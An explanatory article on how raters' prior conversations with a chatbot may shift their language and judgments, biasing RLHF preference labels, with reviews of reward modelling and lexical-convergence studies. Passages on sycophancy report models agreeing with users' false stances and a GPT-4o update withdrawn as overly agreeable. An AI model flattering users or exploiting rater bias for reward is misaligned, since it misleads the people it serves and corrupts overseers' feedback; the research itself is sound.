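# User convergence toward a chatbot's framing as a bias in human feedback

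## How could a rater's contact with a chatbot affect the feedback used to train it?

Human judgments shape much of the behavior of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers take a model that has already learned to produce text, show people several of its answers to the same request, record which answer they prefer, and train the model to write more answers like it. This method treats the people as independent judges. But many of them have already talked with the model, for a few minutes or for months, and people in conversation tend to start talking more like their partner. This is an example of convergence, in which one party's language or judgment becomes more like the other's. If a person converges toward a chatbot and then rates it, the rating may partly reflect what the chatbot has already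 written.

Suppose a manager tells a chatbot that one of her employees, normally quick, has been tired for three weeks, and asks what to do. The chatbot describes the problem as burnout and suggests a lighter workload, though a new baby, a sleep disorder or a second job would also fit what she wrote. Some turns later, she asks for help preparing to talk with him and is shown two answers to choose between. Answer A is a plan for a talk about his burnout, and answer B is a plan for finding out what is wrong. Her choice may be used to train the next model.

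### From a choice to a trained model

A preference label records which of two or more answers a person judged better. Labels come from raters, whom developers or their contractors pay, and from ordinary users. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes the usual route from labels to a finished model. Developers begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates a curated set of good answers. They then use the preference labels to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a conversation and a candidate answer and returns a single number, the reward, that should be higher the more people would like the answer. Finally, they train the chatbot (called the "policy") to write answers that earn a high reward.

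Training a reward model requires a rule that connects choices to numbers. The usual one is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two answers, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the manager's answer A, the burnout plan, has a reward of 1.5 and answer B has a reward of 2.0, the difference is −0.5 and the formula gives a 38% chance that a person picks A. With equal rewards, the chance would be 50%. The probability depends only on the difference, so adding ten points to both rewards doesn't change it.

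In practice, developers know the choices and want the rewards, so they adjust the reward model until the formula makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta did this for its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, by minimizing −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the labeled pairs. Meta's reward model takes the whole conversation so far as input along with each answer, so it scores the answer as a continuation of that conversation, with whatever words and assumptions the conversation already contains.

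For the last stage there is a plain description in OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company gives the model a prompt, rates the responses according to its reward signals, and updates the model so that higher-rated responses become more likely and lower-rated ones less so. Developers usually add a penalty for straying too far from the starting model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the goal as

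maximize: average reward − (1/β) × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities for possible answers have moved from the old ones. A larger β weakens the penalty and lets the reward dominate, along with any bias in it.

A preference label records a rater's choice but not the reasons for it. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats preference data as a proxy for values that nobody can write down exactly. The companion *Lecture 8* lists what a single reward number reflects: helpfulness and honesty, but also the annotator's psychology, the interface, and any nudge from the framing of the comparison. A good statistical fit does not rule out a bias that raters share. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022),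 Anthropic's account of an early assistant, compared the formula's predicted percentages with raters' actual choices and found a very close match for models trained on helpfulness data alone. But the test and training choices came from the same collection effort, so a shared bias would appear in both and the match would be just as close.

### How much of the model a judge has already read

A new rater who sees one prompt and two answers has the least exposure to the model, because those answers are the only text by the model that the rater reads during the task. Raters have more exposure in what Nie and colleagues call static annotation, where they read a finished conversation and judge the final response without having had to reply to the model themselves.

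In a multi-turn session, the rater both talks with the model and judges its answers. Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers ask the model for help with any text-based task, choose the more helpful and honest of two answers, and continue the conversation from that answer. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. By the fourth, the worker had already read six answers, chosen three and written a follow-up to each of those three.

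Workers' exposure to the chatbot also built up across conversations. Early on, the team identified its most prolific workers on the crowdwork platform MTurk, roughly 20 people who had produced about 80% of the data so far, and chose from them a list of workers to keep. The datasets grew to some 162,000 comparisons, including those in which workers tried to provoke harmful answers. If the 80% share had held throughout, each of the 20 would have made around 6,500 choices on average. For about five weeks, the team also gave workers newly trained models roughly once a week, so a worker could end up judging a model trained on their own earlier labels.

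Many raters probably still have long contact with one family of models. Lambert explains that developers want labels on answers from the model being trained or a closely related one, and that under a typical contract, a data vendor delivers weekly batches for about six weeks.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) more cleanly separates the scores people give before and after exposure to a model within a conversation. In late 2023, the researchers recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 models. Up to four models answered the opening prompt, and the participant scored each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The conversation continued with the top-scoring model, and the participant scored two new answers from it at every later turn. The first scores therefore came from someone who had not yet interacted with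 any model in that conversation, and the later ones from someone who had been reading answers from the model they initially scored highest. This exposure was short, since conversations averaged 3.4 turns. Also, 84% of participants had used language models before, directly or inside other products, and the figure would surely be higher today. The data remain in use, for instance in *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalized training.

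Among raters, users who give feedback after release have had the longest contact with the chatbot, and their contact is the least documented. The simplest form of this feedback is the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. In April 2025, OpenAI added thumbs data from ChatGPT as an extra reward signal in an update to GPT-4o, then withdrew the update within days because the model had become noticeably eager to please. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes together caused this, and that user feedback can sometimes favor more agreeable responses.

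Few users rate a chatbot's responses. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) covers 372 users of Cider Chat, a chat tool for programmers, over nine weeks; they rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. Approval or annoyance can also be inferred from the user's next message, which was possible in about 67% of the conversations. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) presents a method for training models directly on users' conversations and the comments in them. With such signals, convergence could show up in the feedback itself. If the manager writes back that the burnout angle makes sense, a classifier will count her as satisfied, and the phrase she used to express her satisfaction came from the model.

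Nie and colleagues, whose models went live between July 2024 and April 2025, combined feedback from finished chats, live chats with a choice of answers at each turn, and user signals. Trained annotators supplied the main reward. The team kept only two user signals, a thumbs-up and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes, and used them to select training examples. When comparing two models in live chat, they continued each conversation with a randomly chosen answer, regardless of which one the annotator preferred. This kept the history from favoring either model, but the annotator had still read both models' answers throughout the conversation.

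The largest developers publish less. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic mentions workers who help to improve its models through "preference selection" but does not say what those workers read beforehand. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that interactions with ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex may be used in training, depending on users' settings, but does not specify whether they serve as text to learn from or as judgments. Many labels now come from AI judges instead of people. Lambert describes the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models as unknown, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the feedback comes from people, or how much comes from people who have chatted with the model first.

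### Words, framing, judgments and preferences

"Convergence" covers several different changes in the manager, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the next.

| What converges | Before the chat | After the chat |
|---|---|---|
| Words | She writes "tired" | She writes "burnout" |
| Framing | She asks what is going on with him | She asks how much work to take off him, which assumes that work is the cause |
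| Judgment of fact or value | She would put the chance of burnout at one in five | She would put it at three in five, having learned nothing new about him |
| Preference between answers | She would choose B, the plan for finding out | She chooses A, because it keeps the diagnosis |

Lexical entrainment is the reuse of a partner's term when another was available, and psychologists have studied it with human and computer partners. People can do this without accepting what the term implies. The manager may type "burnout" because it is quicker than "whatever is wrong with him", without believing that he is burned out. She may also adopt the chatbot's framing without its vocabulary, continuing to write "tired" but asking only about workload. Her judgment may change without affecting her preference, if she now suspects burnout but thinks a decent manager asks before concluding. And she may pick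 A while doubting the diagnosis, because A follows smoothly from what she has just read.

How far a rater's preference can shift probably depends on the two answers being compared. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, accept that labels are plausibly sound where one answer is clearly better. They worry about unfamiliar or value-laden questions, on which people often have no settled preference and form one on the spot from whatever is salient. The manager's choice is closer to this second kind. If answer A had been full of errors, a few turns of talk about burnout would have been unlikely to make the manager choose it. Subtle errors might not have prevented that choice, since raters may not look for them. Bai and colleagues did not expect their crowdworkers to do much fact-checking, and found that they often preferred answers containing web links that did not work.

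### What counts as contamination

Contamination is the part of a label that comes from prior exposure to the model and not from the merits of the answers compared. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk supply a convenient way to write it down. Their own subject is the stress of annotation work, and they offer a hypothesis and a plan for an audit, without data so far. They let the reward depend on the rater's state at the time of judging. If the relevant state is exposure to the model, the formula for an exposed rater can take this form:

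P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B) + c)

Here r(A) and r(B) reflect the answers' merits, and c is the contamination, on the same scale. The merits favored the manager's answer, B, by 0.5, which gave A a 38% chance of being preferred. If c is 0.8, the sum becomes 0.3 and A's chance rises to 57%. A reward model that fits such labels will score A, the burnout plan, above B, the open-minded one.

The formula uses the difference between the two answers, so exposure matters only when one answer carries over more from earlier turns than the other. If both keep the burnout diagnosis, or neither does, c should be close to zero. In PRISM's later turns both answers come from one model, so a general fondness for its style largely cancels out. The remaining effect comes from cases where one answer keeps an earlier word or assumption and the other drops it.

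To bias the feedback, the contamination must also push many people in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that independent influences centered on zero behave like noise and average out as labels accumulate, while a persistent shift in one direction remains. A chatbot that describes tired employees to thousands of managers in much the same terms could plausibly cause such a shift.

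"Merits" is the hard part of the definition. The first reply may have taught the manager something true, such as which signs tend to distinguish burnout from an ordinary bad month, and her employee may show those signs of burnout. She then rates A higher because she has become a better judge. Or A may deserve some credit for continuity, since a reply that ignores the conversation so far is usually a poor one. In both cases, exposure changed the label without contaminating it. To separate the two cases, a researcher would want people who judge the same pair in the same conversation and differ only in their earlier contact with the model. Existing datasets rarely allow this. They contain prompts, answers and labels, often timestamps and sometimes rater IDs, but Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that they usually don't record what the rater had seen before.

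This influence runs in the opposite direction from sycophancy, a better-known problem in which a model tends to endorse what the user believes or wants to hear at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. Shapira and colleagues measure sycophancy as the rate at which a model agrees with a false stance in the user's message. A sycophantic model moves toward a view the user already holds, whereas the manager moved toward a view the model supplied. By the fifth turn, both processes can produce the same text, with a user who speaks of burnout and an assistant that agrees, which complicates any test that looks only at the agreement. The two can also reinforce each other, because a rater who has adopted the model's diagnosis may then reward the model for endorsing it.

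For contact with a chatbot to bias the model along the route in the manager's story, all of these claims have to hold:

1. People take over words from computers, and from today's language models in particular.
2. Some of the model's framing and judgment comes along with the words.
3. Raters hold their preferences between answers loosely enough for earlier contact to move them.
4. Exposed people favor answers that keep what the model has already written, by more than the answers deserve.
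5. The tilt runs in a common direction, and training carries it from the labels into the model's behavior.

The effect might not depend on the opening claims, since mere familiarity could bias a person's choice without changing their vocabulary or beliefs. It does depend on the last two, because if exposed people do not favor repeated content, or if training removes the bias, the model stays the same even if many managers have started to say "burnout".

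## Do people take over a computer's words?

Researchers have mostly studied this question with machines far simpler than today's chatbots. They often hoped that users would adopt the system's words, because early dialog systems could process only a limited vocabulary. These experiments give some idea of how likely the manager is to go from "tired" to "burnout" when a machine supplies the word.

### How seldom people choose the same word

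People who name things independently seldom choose the same name. In the 1980s, Furnas and colleagues found that two people chose the same word for the same computer command with a probability of only 0.07 to 0.18. To get rid of a file, someone might try "remove", "delete", "erase", "kill" or "trash". Furnas's team called this the vocabulary problem, and Brennan (1996), in *Lexical Entrainment in Spontaneous Dialog*, explains why it was hard to solve by engineering. Even with 20 synonyms for a command, agreement reached only about 80%. Synonyms for different commands also overlapped, so in a program with just 25 commands, two people who typed the same word meant the same command only 15% of the time.

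These low rates make convergence easier to detect. If two parties to a conversation use the same term for something much more often than this, coincidence is a poor explanation.

Human partners often come to use the same terms. In card-matching studies by Brennan and Clark, people in different conversations had only a 10% chance of using the same term for a common object, but people in the same conversation settled on shared terms. The researchers had pairs of people who could not see each other talk as they arranged identical sets of picture cards in the same order. The four cards of interest showed a shoe, a dog, a car and a fish. At first there was only one of each, so "the fish" was enough to identify the card. Then the researchers added other shoes, dogs, cars and fish, and speakers needed longer names, such as "the rainbow fish". Finally, the researchers removed the extra cards, so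 "the fish" would again have been enough.

In the first of these final rounds, speakers in two experiments kept exactly the same term 46 to 52% of the time, although a simpler one was available and they had talked about an average of 11 other objects since last mentioning that object. Under the strict coding, shortening "the big red dog with the tongue hanging out" to "the big red dog with the tongue" counted as a change. Speakers kept a long term more often if they had used it for four rounds rather than one.

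Brennan and Clark explain this as a conceptual pact, a temporary agreement to think of an object in a certain way, which the shared term marks. In a third experiment, they gave some speakers a new partner for the final rounds, and these speakers were more likely to go back to "the fish". Brennan suggests that a familiar partner may help a speaker remember the old term, and that a new partner may push for the short one. When one speaker began to describe "a fish with different colors", the new partner cut in with "yeah", and the pair said "fish" from then on.

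These studies measured how long people keep using a term that a pair has worked out together. The manager's case differs because she already had her own word and the chatbot replaced it.

### A computer that answers in a different word

Brennan's computer experiments come closer to this. With three colleagues, she ran two studies of what looked like a database system, one in typed text and one in speech. Both used the "Wizard of Oz" method, in which a researcher secretly produces the computer's side of the conversation. Users saw a spreadsheet about imaginary people and asked the system for the missing facts. The columns had no labels, so users had to find their own words for what was in them.

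A user might ask what college Aida attends. For a third of the items, the answer repeated the user's word. For another third, it used a different word without comment, as in "the school Aida attends is Williams", which Brennan calls an embedded correction. For the remaining third, the system made an exposed correction, first asking whether by "college" the user meant "school" and answering after the user said yes. Users then had three more occasions to mention the same thing, and the researchers recorded whether they changed their word. The researchers had some users work down the columns and others across the rows to control whether the next mention came immediately or after questions about several other things.

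| How often users adopted the system's word | Text | Speech |
|---|---|---|
| At the first opportunity after an embedded correction | 37% | 58% |
| At the first opportunity after an exposed correction | 94% | 88% |
| When the next mention came immediately | 72% | 87% |
| When the next mention came after a delay | 59% | 59% |

The embedded corrections are more informative, because the system had already understood the user's own word. It gave the right answer when the user said "college", so the user did not need to switch to "school". The manager did not need to switch either, since her chatbot understood "tired" and replied with "burned out" without asking whether that was what she meant. Her case is therefore comparable to the 37% and 58% rates. The much higher rates for exposed corrections mostly show that people comply when a machine questions their choice of word.

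The last two rows of the table mix both kinds of correction. For embedded corrections alone, Brennan reports that a delay lowered adoption by 19 percentage points in text and 38 in speech. If immediate and delayed mentions were equally common, adoption fell from about 47% to 28% in text and from about 77% to 39% in speech. Much of the effect therefore faded within a few questions, but a good part remained.

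Brennan compares the 58% in speech with the 46 to 52% from the card-matching studies and concludes that people adopt a computer's terms at least as readily as a person's. The comparison is loose because the card players were keeping a term, while the database users were giving one up. She also reports no baseline for how many users would have switched from "college" to "school" without any prompting.

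A later experiment, reported in *Rapid Lexical Alignment to a Conversational Agent* (Ostrand, Ferreira and Piorkowski, 2023), did include a baseline. In it, 120 students ordered supplies for a company with the help of a simulated agent. In each of six rounds, the agent named eight items, and the student picked each one from four pictures. The student then typed orders for the same items in a new random sequence. About half of the items had two acceptable names, such as "couch" and "sofa", and the agent always used the less popular one. A control group of 30 students, who placed their orders without having seen the agent's wording, used the less popular name 21.7% of the time.

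The other 90 students fell into three groups, which differed in how often the agent understood the popular name. Students used the agent's word 66.5% of the time even when the agent always understood the popular name, 72.2% when it understood it half the time, at random, and 76.4% when it never did. Reading the agent's word once therefore added about 45 percentage points, and the threat of not being understood added another 10. On average, seven other items came between reading a name and having to produce one. The effect was present from the start and did not grow over the session.

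This effect is larger than the one Brennan found for embedded corrections in text, but the agent's word was also easier to adopt in this task, because the students had not yet typed a word of their own for the item and so had none to give up.

### Computers compared with people

*The role of beliefs in lexical alignment* (Branigan, Pickering and colleagues, 2011) reports five experiments, some in text and some in speech, on whether people treat a computer's words differently from a person's. Participants alternated between naming pictures and picking out the pictures that an unseen partner had named. The researchers told some participants that the partner was a person and others that it was a computer, but gave all of them scripted responses so that only their beliefs about the partner differed. Participants tended to repeat the partner's names for the pictures in both cases, but more so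 when they believed the partner was a computer, and more with a computer that seemed less capable.

The difference was large in an earlier experiment by the same group, described in the review *Linguistic alignment between people and computers* (Branigan, Pickering and colleagues, 2010). Participants believed their partner was either a computer or a person, but the same program produced the partner's turns in both cases. Each object had one name that people strongly preferred, such as "bench", and another that was acceptable but unpopular, such as "seat". Participants first called the object a "bench" twice, and both times saw on the screen that their partner had chosen the right picture. Then the partner called it a "seat". On their next turn, participants switched to the unpopular name 67% of the time if they thought their partner was a computer, and 15% of the time if they thought it was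 a person.

Participants' opinion of the computer also affected how much they converged toward it, even when that opinion was based on very little. In another experiment from the review, people saw one of two startup screens. One was labeled "Basic version" and showed a 1987 copyright notice and a magazine review that praised its low price. The other was labeled "Advanced version: Professional edition" and showed a current copyright notice and a review that praised its sophisticated technology. The program was identical in both cases and made no errors. Afterwards, participants rated the advanced version as more competent, and they had converged more toward the basic one.

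People seem to revise such opinions more readily when their partner is a person. When participants got no sign of whether their partner understood them, they repeated the words of a supposed non-native speaker of English more than those of a native speaker. The difference disappeared once they could see that their partner understood them. The same evidence did not have this effect with computers. Branigan and colleagues suggest in their 2010 review that people can't easily guess what a computer knows, so they start from a cautious assumption and stick to it.

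Other experiments found no such gap between computers and people. In *Does voice anthropomorphism affect lexical alignment in speech-based human-computer dialogue?*, Cowan and Branigan (2015) found that people in spoken conversation had a very strong tendency to reuse their partner's words, whether the partner was a human or a computer. Whether the computer's voice sounded human made no difference.

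Cowan, Branigan and colleagues (2015) ran a companion study of grammar, *Voice anthropomorphism, interlocutor modelling and alignment effects on syntactic choices*, in which 42 people described pictures of one person giving something to another. Speakers can say "giving the apple to the waitress" or "giving the waitress the apple". Participants used the version with "to" 75% of the time after hearing it from their partner, and 59% of the time after hearing the other version. The gap was 16 percentage points overall, 12 with a human partner, 15 with a robotic voice and 20 with a more natural synthetic voice, but the differences between partners were not statistically significant.

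With 14 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference, and the figures do lean toward more imitation of computers than of people, as in Branigan's earlier results. But they also show more imitation of the natural computer voice than of the robotic one. Branigan's results would predict the reverse, because 63 listeners in a separate check had judged a computer with the natural voice to be more advanced, flexible and competent. A second experiment, with 57 people, used a construction that English speakers normally avoid, "the circle that's purple" for "the purple circle". Participants produced it only about 2% of the time overall and slightly more often after hearing it, again with no reliable difference between partners.

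People may copy a computer's words differently from its grammar. Speakers can usually tell that they are choosing between "bench" and "seat", but are less likely to notice which of two sentence patterns they have used. An older experiment in the 2010 review fits this account. Participants copied the sentence patterns of a "computer" more than those of a "human" when they described an event with the verb their partner had just used, which made the two patterns easy to compare. When the verb was different, they copied both partners equally. The Cowan and Branigan result fits less well because it concerned words.

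In an experiment with a robot, people picked up terms from the robot and kept using some of them after the interaction ended, which is called carry-over. The effects were similar but stronger with a human peer. With both kinds of partner, people who scored higher on openness to experience were more likely to adopt unconventional terms.

The experiments consistently show that people converge toward a machine's language, in words or in grammar. They don't settle whether people converge more toward computers or toward other people, which may depend on the decade, the task, or how limited the machine appears.

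### Words that are not synonyms

"Couch" and "sofa" mean the same thing, and so do "college" and "school" in Brennan's database. "Burnout" has a more specific meaning than "tired" because it includes a cause. Someone who switches from "tired" to "burnout" therefore makes a bigger change than the students who ordered a "sofa" instead of a "couch".

Human partners can converge on a scheme for describing things as well as on single words. In a maze game that Garrod and Anderson used in the 1980s, players who heard their partner say "I'm two along, four up" tended to answer in the same style, and players who heard "I'm at B4" tended to use coordinates too. They applied their partner's scheme even to places the partner had not mentioned.

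In *Nontrivial Lexical Convergence in a Geography-Themed Game*, Bergqvist, Manuvinakurike and colleagues (2020) tested whether people adopt a computer agent's wording for directions. Thirty-two American players, recruited on MTurk, each described the location of countries on a world map to an agent called Nellie, which a researcher secretly controlled. For the first four countries, Nellie avoided direction words while the researcher noted which ones the player used. For the next four, Nellie asked follow-up questions in the opposite style. If a player had said that Austria is directly above Italy, Nellie might ask whether it was to the west of Hungary. Nellie then stopped using these expressions, and the researchers watched whether the player kept using them.

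The agent used a compass direction for something else, and the player had to infer that "north" could replace "above". This influence is fairly indirect, and it is realistic because a chatbot's follow-up questions also introduce terms without correcting the user.

| Expression that Nellie introduced | Players | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compass directions ("north", "west") | 10 | 15% | 53% | 65% |
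| Viewer's directions ("left", "above") | 7 | 18% | 53% | 40% |
| "Borders" | 9 | 0% | 31% | 26% |
| "Next to" | 6 | 1% | 28% | 5% |

Each percentage is an expression's average share of the location terms the researchers counted. Players took up compass directions and "borders" and kept using them after Nellie stopped. They took up "next to" only briefly. The rise in "left" and "above" was not statistically significant, and the rise in compass directions became significant only in the last stage.

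Bergqvist and colleagues had expected players to resist compass directions, because these take more thought and players reported being less used to them. They found the opposite, and suggested that players recognized compass directions and borders as the proper way to talk about maps and saw "next to" and "left" as a step down. This explanation is plausible, but the study was small, with six to ten players in each group. If it is right, people adopt a machine's words selectively, and are more likely to keep a word that sounds like what a competent person would say on the subject, such as "burnout", which sounds more professional than "tired".

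People can also refuse to adopt a word. The 2010 review mentions advocates in disputes over "fetus" and "unborn child" who would not use each other's terms because they rejected the connotations. These experiments mostly did not test whether people who adopt a term also accept what it implies, because the words used in them mostly had no implications that participants would dispute.

### Three explanations

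The 2010 review sets out three explanations for why people take over a partner's words. The first is priming. Reading or hearing a word activates it in memory, and some of that activation lingers, so the word comes to mind more easily later. Because priming is automatic, it should not depend on what the person thinks of the partner. The second explanation is that speakers pick words they expect the partner to understand, which psychologists call audience design. If the computer has just written "seat", "seat" is a safe choice. The third is that people may repeat a partner's words to be polite, to be liked, or because they like the partner and want to be similar. In one field experiment, waitresses got larger tips when they repeated customers' orders word for word than when they paraphrased them.

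All three can operate in the same conversation. They differ in what they predict for machines that keep getting better.

| Explanation | Computer compared with a person | As the computer becomes more capable | Once the conversation is over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priming | The same, if the person pays equal attention | No change | Fades gradually |
| Choosing words the partner will understand | More convergence | Less convergence | Stops, unless the next listener needs the same words |
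| Social affiliation | The same or less | More, if the computer comes to seem more like a social partner | Could last if the person still wants to resemble the partner |

The best evidence for priming comes from cases where the need to be understood should have had little effect. Database users gave up a word that had just worked. Grammatical convergence was about as strong with people as with machines. According to the 2010 review, speakers rarely notice that they are converging, which is consistent with an automatic process. People who kept using a robot's terms after the interaction no longer needed it to understand them.

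But priming cannot be the only cause. The "Basic" and "Advanced" computers showed participants the same words, and the supposed human and computer partners also behaved identically, yet the amount of convergence differed. Ostrand and colleagues make the same point about their three groups, which read the same words from the agent but used them at different rates. They also argue that the seven items between reading a word and typing it would have reduced any immediate priming. This argument is weaker, because some versions of the priming account include a slower kind of learning from each use of a word, which could easily outlast seven items. Brennan's inference that convergence in her delayed condition points to a deliberate strategy has the same weakness.

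Audience design explains the difference between 67% and 15% well, along with the extra convergence toward a machine that looked outdated. Koulouri, Lauria and Macredie (2014), in *Do (and say) as I say*, reached a similar view from simulated conversations with a computer, in which people seemed to use shared vocabulary to make up for having less visual information. Audience design has more trouble explaining why people converged even when they had proof that they didn't need to. Participants who had twice seen a computer understand "bench" still switched to "seat". In Ostrand's experiment, participants used the agent's word two-thirds of the time even when the agent understood everything.

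Audience design could still explain the result if participants expected the machine to be limited and a few successes did not change their minds. Ostrand and colleagues suggest that experience with other conversational agents had taught the students to expect little. But priming would also explain the result, and without a human partner in the experiment, there is no way to tell how much of the 45 percentage points comes from each.

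The case for social affiliation is indirect. People follow some social rules with computers, such as avoiding direct criticism of a computer and doing more work for one that has helped them. The robot's weaker influence also fits affiliation, if people feel less affinity with a robot than with a human peer. The picture-naming experiments count against affiliation as the main cause, because nobody has suggested why people would want a computer's approval more than a person's.

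Koulouri and colleagues found that users perceived conversations with less convergence as less successful. Shared words may make a conversation more pleasant, or errors may reduce both convergence and perceived success, since users in the study tended to introduce new words after something had gone wrong. Either way, users who adopted more of a system's vocabulary would tend to be more satisfied, so a developer who collected feedback from satisfied users would hear disproportionately from them.

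Audience design should cause less convergence with a modern chatbot than it did in these experiments, because few people can still believe that they have to write "burnout" because the machine would not understand "tired". The 2010 review predicted this decline as computers improved and people became more confident about what computers could do. Priming should persist, and there are many more opportunities for it because a chatbot writes whole paragraphs where the older systems produced a line. Affiliation could well grow, since chatbots are friendly and remember earlier conversations.

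The balance among the three causes also affects how much someone who collects preference labels should worry about shared vocabulary. A person who types "seat" only so that a computer will understand it still thinks of the thing as a bench, and has no reason to prefer an answer that says "seat". The other two causes are more likely to affect the rating. A primed word may be easier to read when it reappears in an answer, and someone who feels an affinity with the chatbot may be more inclined to take its side.

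## Do people converge toward today's language models?

Few people now need to copy a chatbot's words to be understood, so users today might do it less than users of older systems did. One large experiment directly tests whether they still do it. The other evidence, from podcasts, logs of real conversations and laboratory games, is harder to interpret.

### An experiment with assigned synonyms

*Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024; expanded 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 496 people played a picture game with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. In each of 12 rounds, the chatbot described one of six pictures. The participant guessed which one, learned whether the guess was right, and then described the correct picture aloud. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to use only one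 word from each of nine pairs of synonyms, such as "mug" and "cup" or "fix" and "repair". They chose at random which word of each pair a participant would read, so a consistent difference between participants who read different words must come from the chatbot's wording.

Participants used a word 61% of the time if the chatbot had used it, and 17% of the time if the chatbot had used its synonym. They then spent three minutes on number and pattern puzzles before describing three new pictures, this time for a human player who might take part in a later game. Without the chatbot, the figures were 58% and 23%, so about four-fifths of the gap remained. In the last task, participants saw both words of each pair next to a picture and picked the one they would rather use. They picked the chatbot's word 63% of the time.

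Everyone in this experiment had read either "mug" or "cup", so the 44-point gap during the game combines a push toward "mug" in one group with a push toward "cup" in the other. If the pushes were equal, each was worth about 22 points. That is half the 45-point effect that Ostrand and colleagues found with their ordering agent, using a control group that had read neither word.

The need to be understood explains little of this result, since participants addressed an imagined person in the final description task and nobody in the choice between two words. Most also seem to have been unaware of the pattern in the chatbot's vocabulary. When the researchers asked whether they had noticed anything about its language, only 15 of the 496 (3%) mentioned it. Both findings fit priming, or slower learning from repeated use, better than a deliberate strategy. Each of the chatbot's words came up in four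 rounds, and participants described the picture themselves every time. Someone who only reads a chatbot's answers, without this practice, might pick up less of its vocabulary.

The choice between two words is the closest of these tasks to a preference label. Random assignment balanced out whatever advantage "mug" has over "cup", so 63% corresponds to a contamination c of about 0.53 in the formula for an exposed rater, compared with the manager's invented 0.8. However, the two options differed by only one word, and it made no difference which was chosen. Two chatbot answers usually differ in many ways that a rater cares about, so one repeated word would probably matter much less.

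The experiment lasted one session, with a break of a few minutes, so it provides little evidence of how much of the effect remains the next day. The same paper uses podcasts to study longer periods.

### Podcasts before and after ChatGPT

The first versions of ChatGPT used some English words unusually often. When Yakura's team had GPT-3.5 Turbo revise scientific abstracts, the odds that an abstract contained "delve" rose about 380-fold. "Delve" also became more common in published writing, but people may have been pasting in text from a model. To rule that out, the team studied unscripted speech. They transcribed podcasts from 2017 to April 2026 and kept 824,634 episodes that a classifier rated as spontaneous, based on hesitations, repetitions and filler words.

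The researchers used a method called synthetic control to estimate how often podcasters would have said "delve" without ChatGPT. They took 100 words whose frequency had followed a similar path over the six years before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They left out the words closest in meaning to "delve", which might have risen or fallen with it, and words that ChatGPT clearly over- or underuses. Then they looked for the weighted average of the 100 words' frequencies that best matched the frequency of "delve" before the release. For example, if 70% of one word's frequency plus 30% of another's had matched it, the same mixture after the release would be the estimate.

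In science and technology podcasts, the share of episodes containing "delve" was about 44% above this estimate 13 to 18 months after the release, with a 95% confidence interval of 22 to 63%. The share was 32% above the estimate in education podcasts and 31% above it in business podcasts, though the education figure was not quite statistically significant. It was 9% above the estimate in a general sample and 7% below it in sports podcasts.

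Two checks make coincidence unlikely. The researchers repeated the procedure for each of the 100 comparison words, treating it as if ChatGPT had favored it, and none departed from its estimate as sharply as "delve" did. They also examined the 36 words that ChatGPT favored most. Of these, 28 became more common after the release and 8 became less common, and the acceleration disappeared when the researchers replaced the release date with earlier dates.

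The podcasts can't show how the words reached the speakers. A host who says "delve" may have picked it up from ChatGPT, from an article that ChatGPT helped to write, or from a guest. Yakura and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated network, in which one highly connected source spreads a word to people who have no direct contact with it. So even a rater who has never used a chatbot may have absorbed some of its vocabulary.

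### Real conversations with ChatGPT

Neither the game nor the podcasts show what people do when they bring their own problem to a chatbot and choose their own words. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, studied this in WildChat, a collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations that users had agreed to share. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and the sample contained up to 5,000 conversations in each of eight languages. Her measure of convergence for a given word is

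P(user uses the word, given that the assistant just did) − P(user uses the word)

Suppose 1,000 user messages each follow a message from the assistant, and 100 of them (10%) contain the word "issue". In 200 cases the assistant has just written "issue", and in 48 of these (24%) the user's next message contains it too. The score is 0.24 − 0.10 = 0.14. A score of zero means the assistant's use of the word made no difference to how often users wrote it, and a negative score means users tended to avoid it. Swapping the roles gives the model's convergence toward the user.

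Blevins computed this for the 100 most frequent nouns in each collection and for function words, such as pronouns, articles and negations. For comparison, she used two collections of English conversations between people: everyday dialogues written for language learners and technical support chats about the Ubuntu operating system.

| Average score, English | Nouns | Function words |
|---|---|---|
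| ChatGPT toward its user | 0.442 | 0.068 |
| User toward ChatGPT | 0.141 | 0.035 |
| Person toward person, everyday dialogues | 0.132 | 0.036 |
| Person toward person, technical support | 0.103 to 0.104 | 0.020 to 0.022 |

She concludes that people converge toward ChatGPT much as they do toward each other, while ChatGPT converges far more than a person would. The model scored higher on convergence than its users in all eight languages. For nouns, users scored between 0.107 and 0.144, and the model between 0.360 and 0.590.

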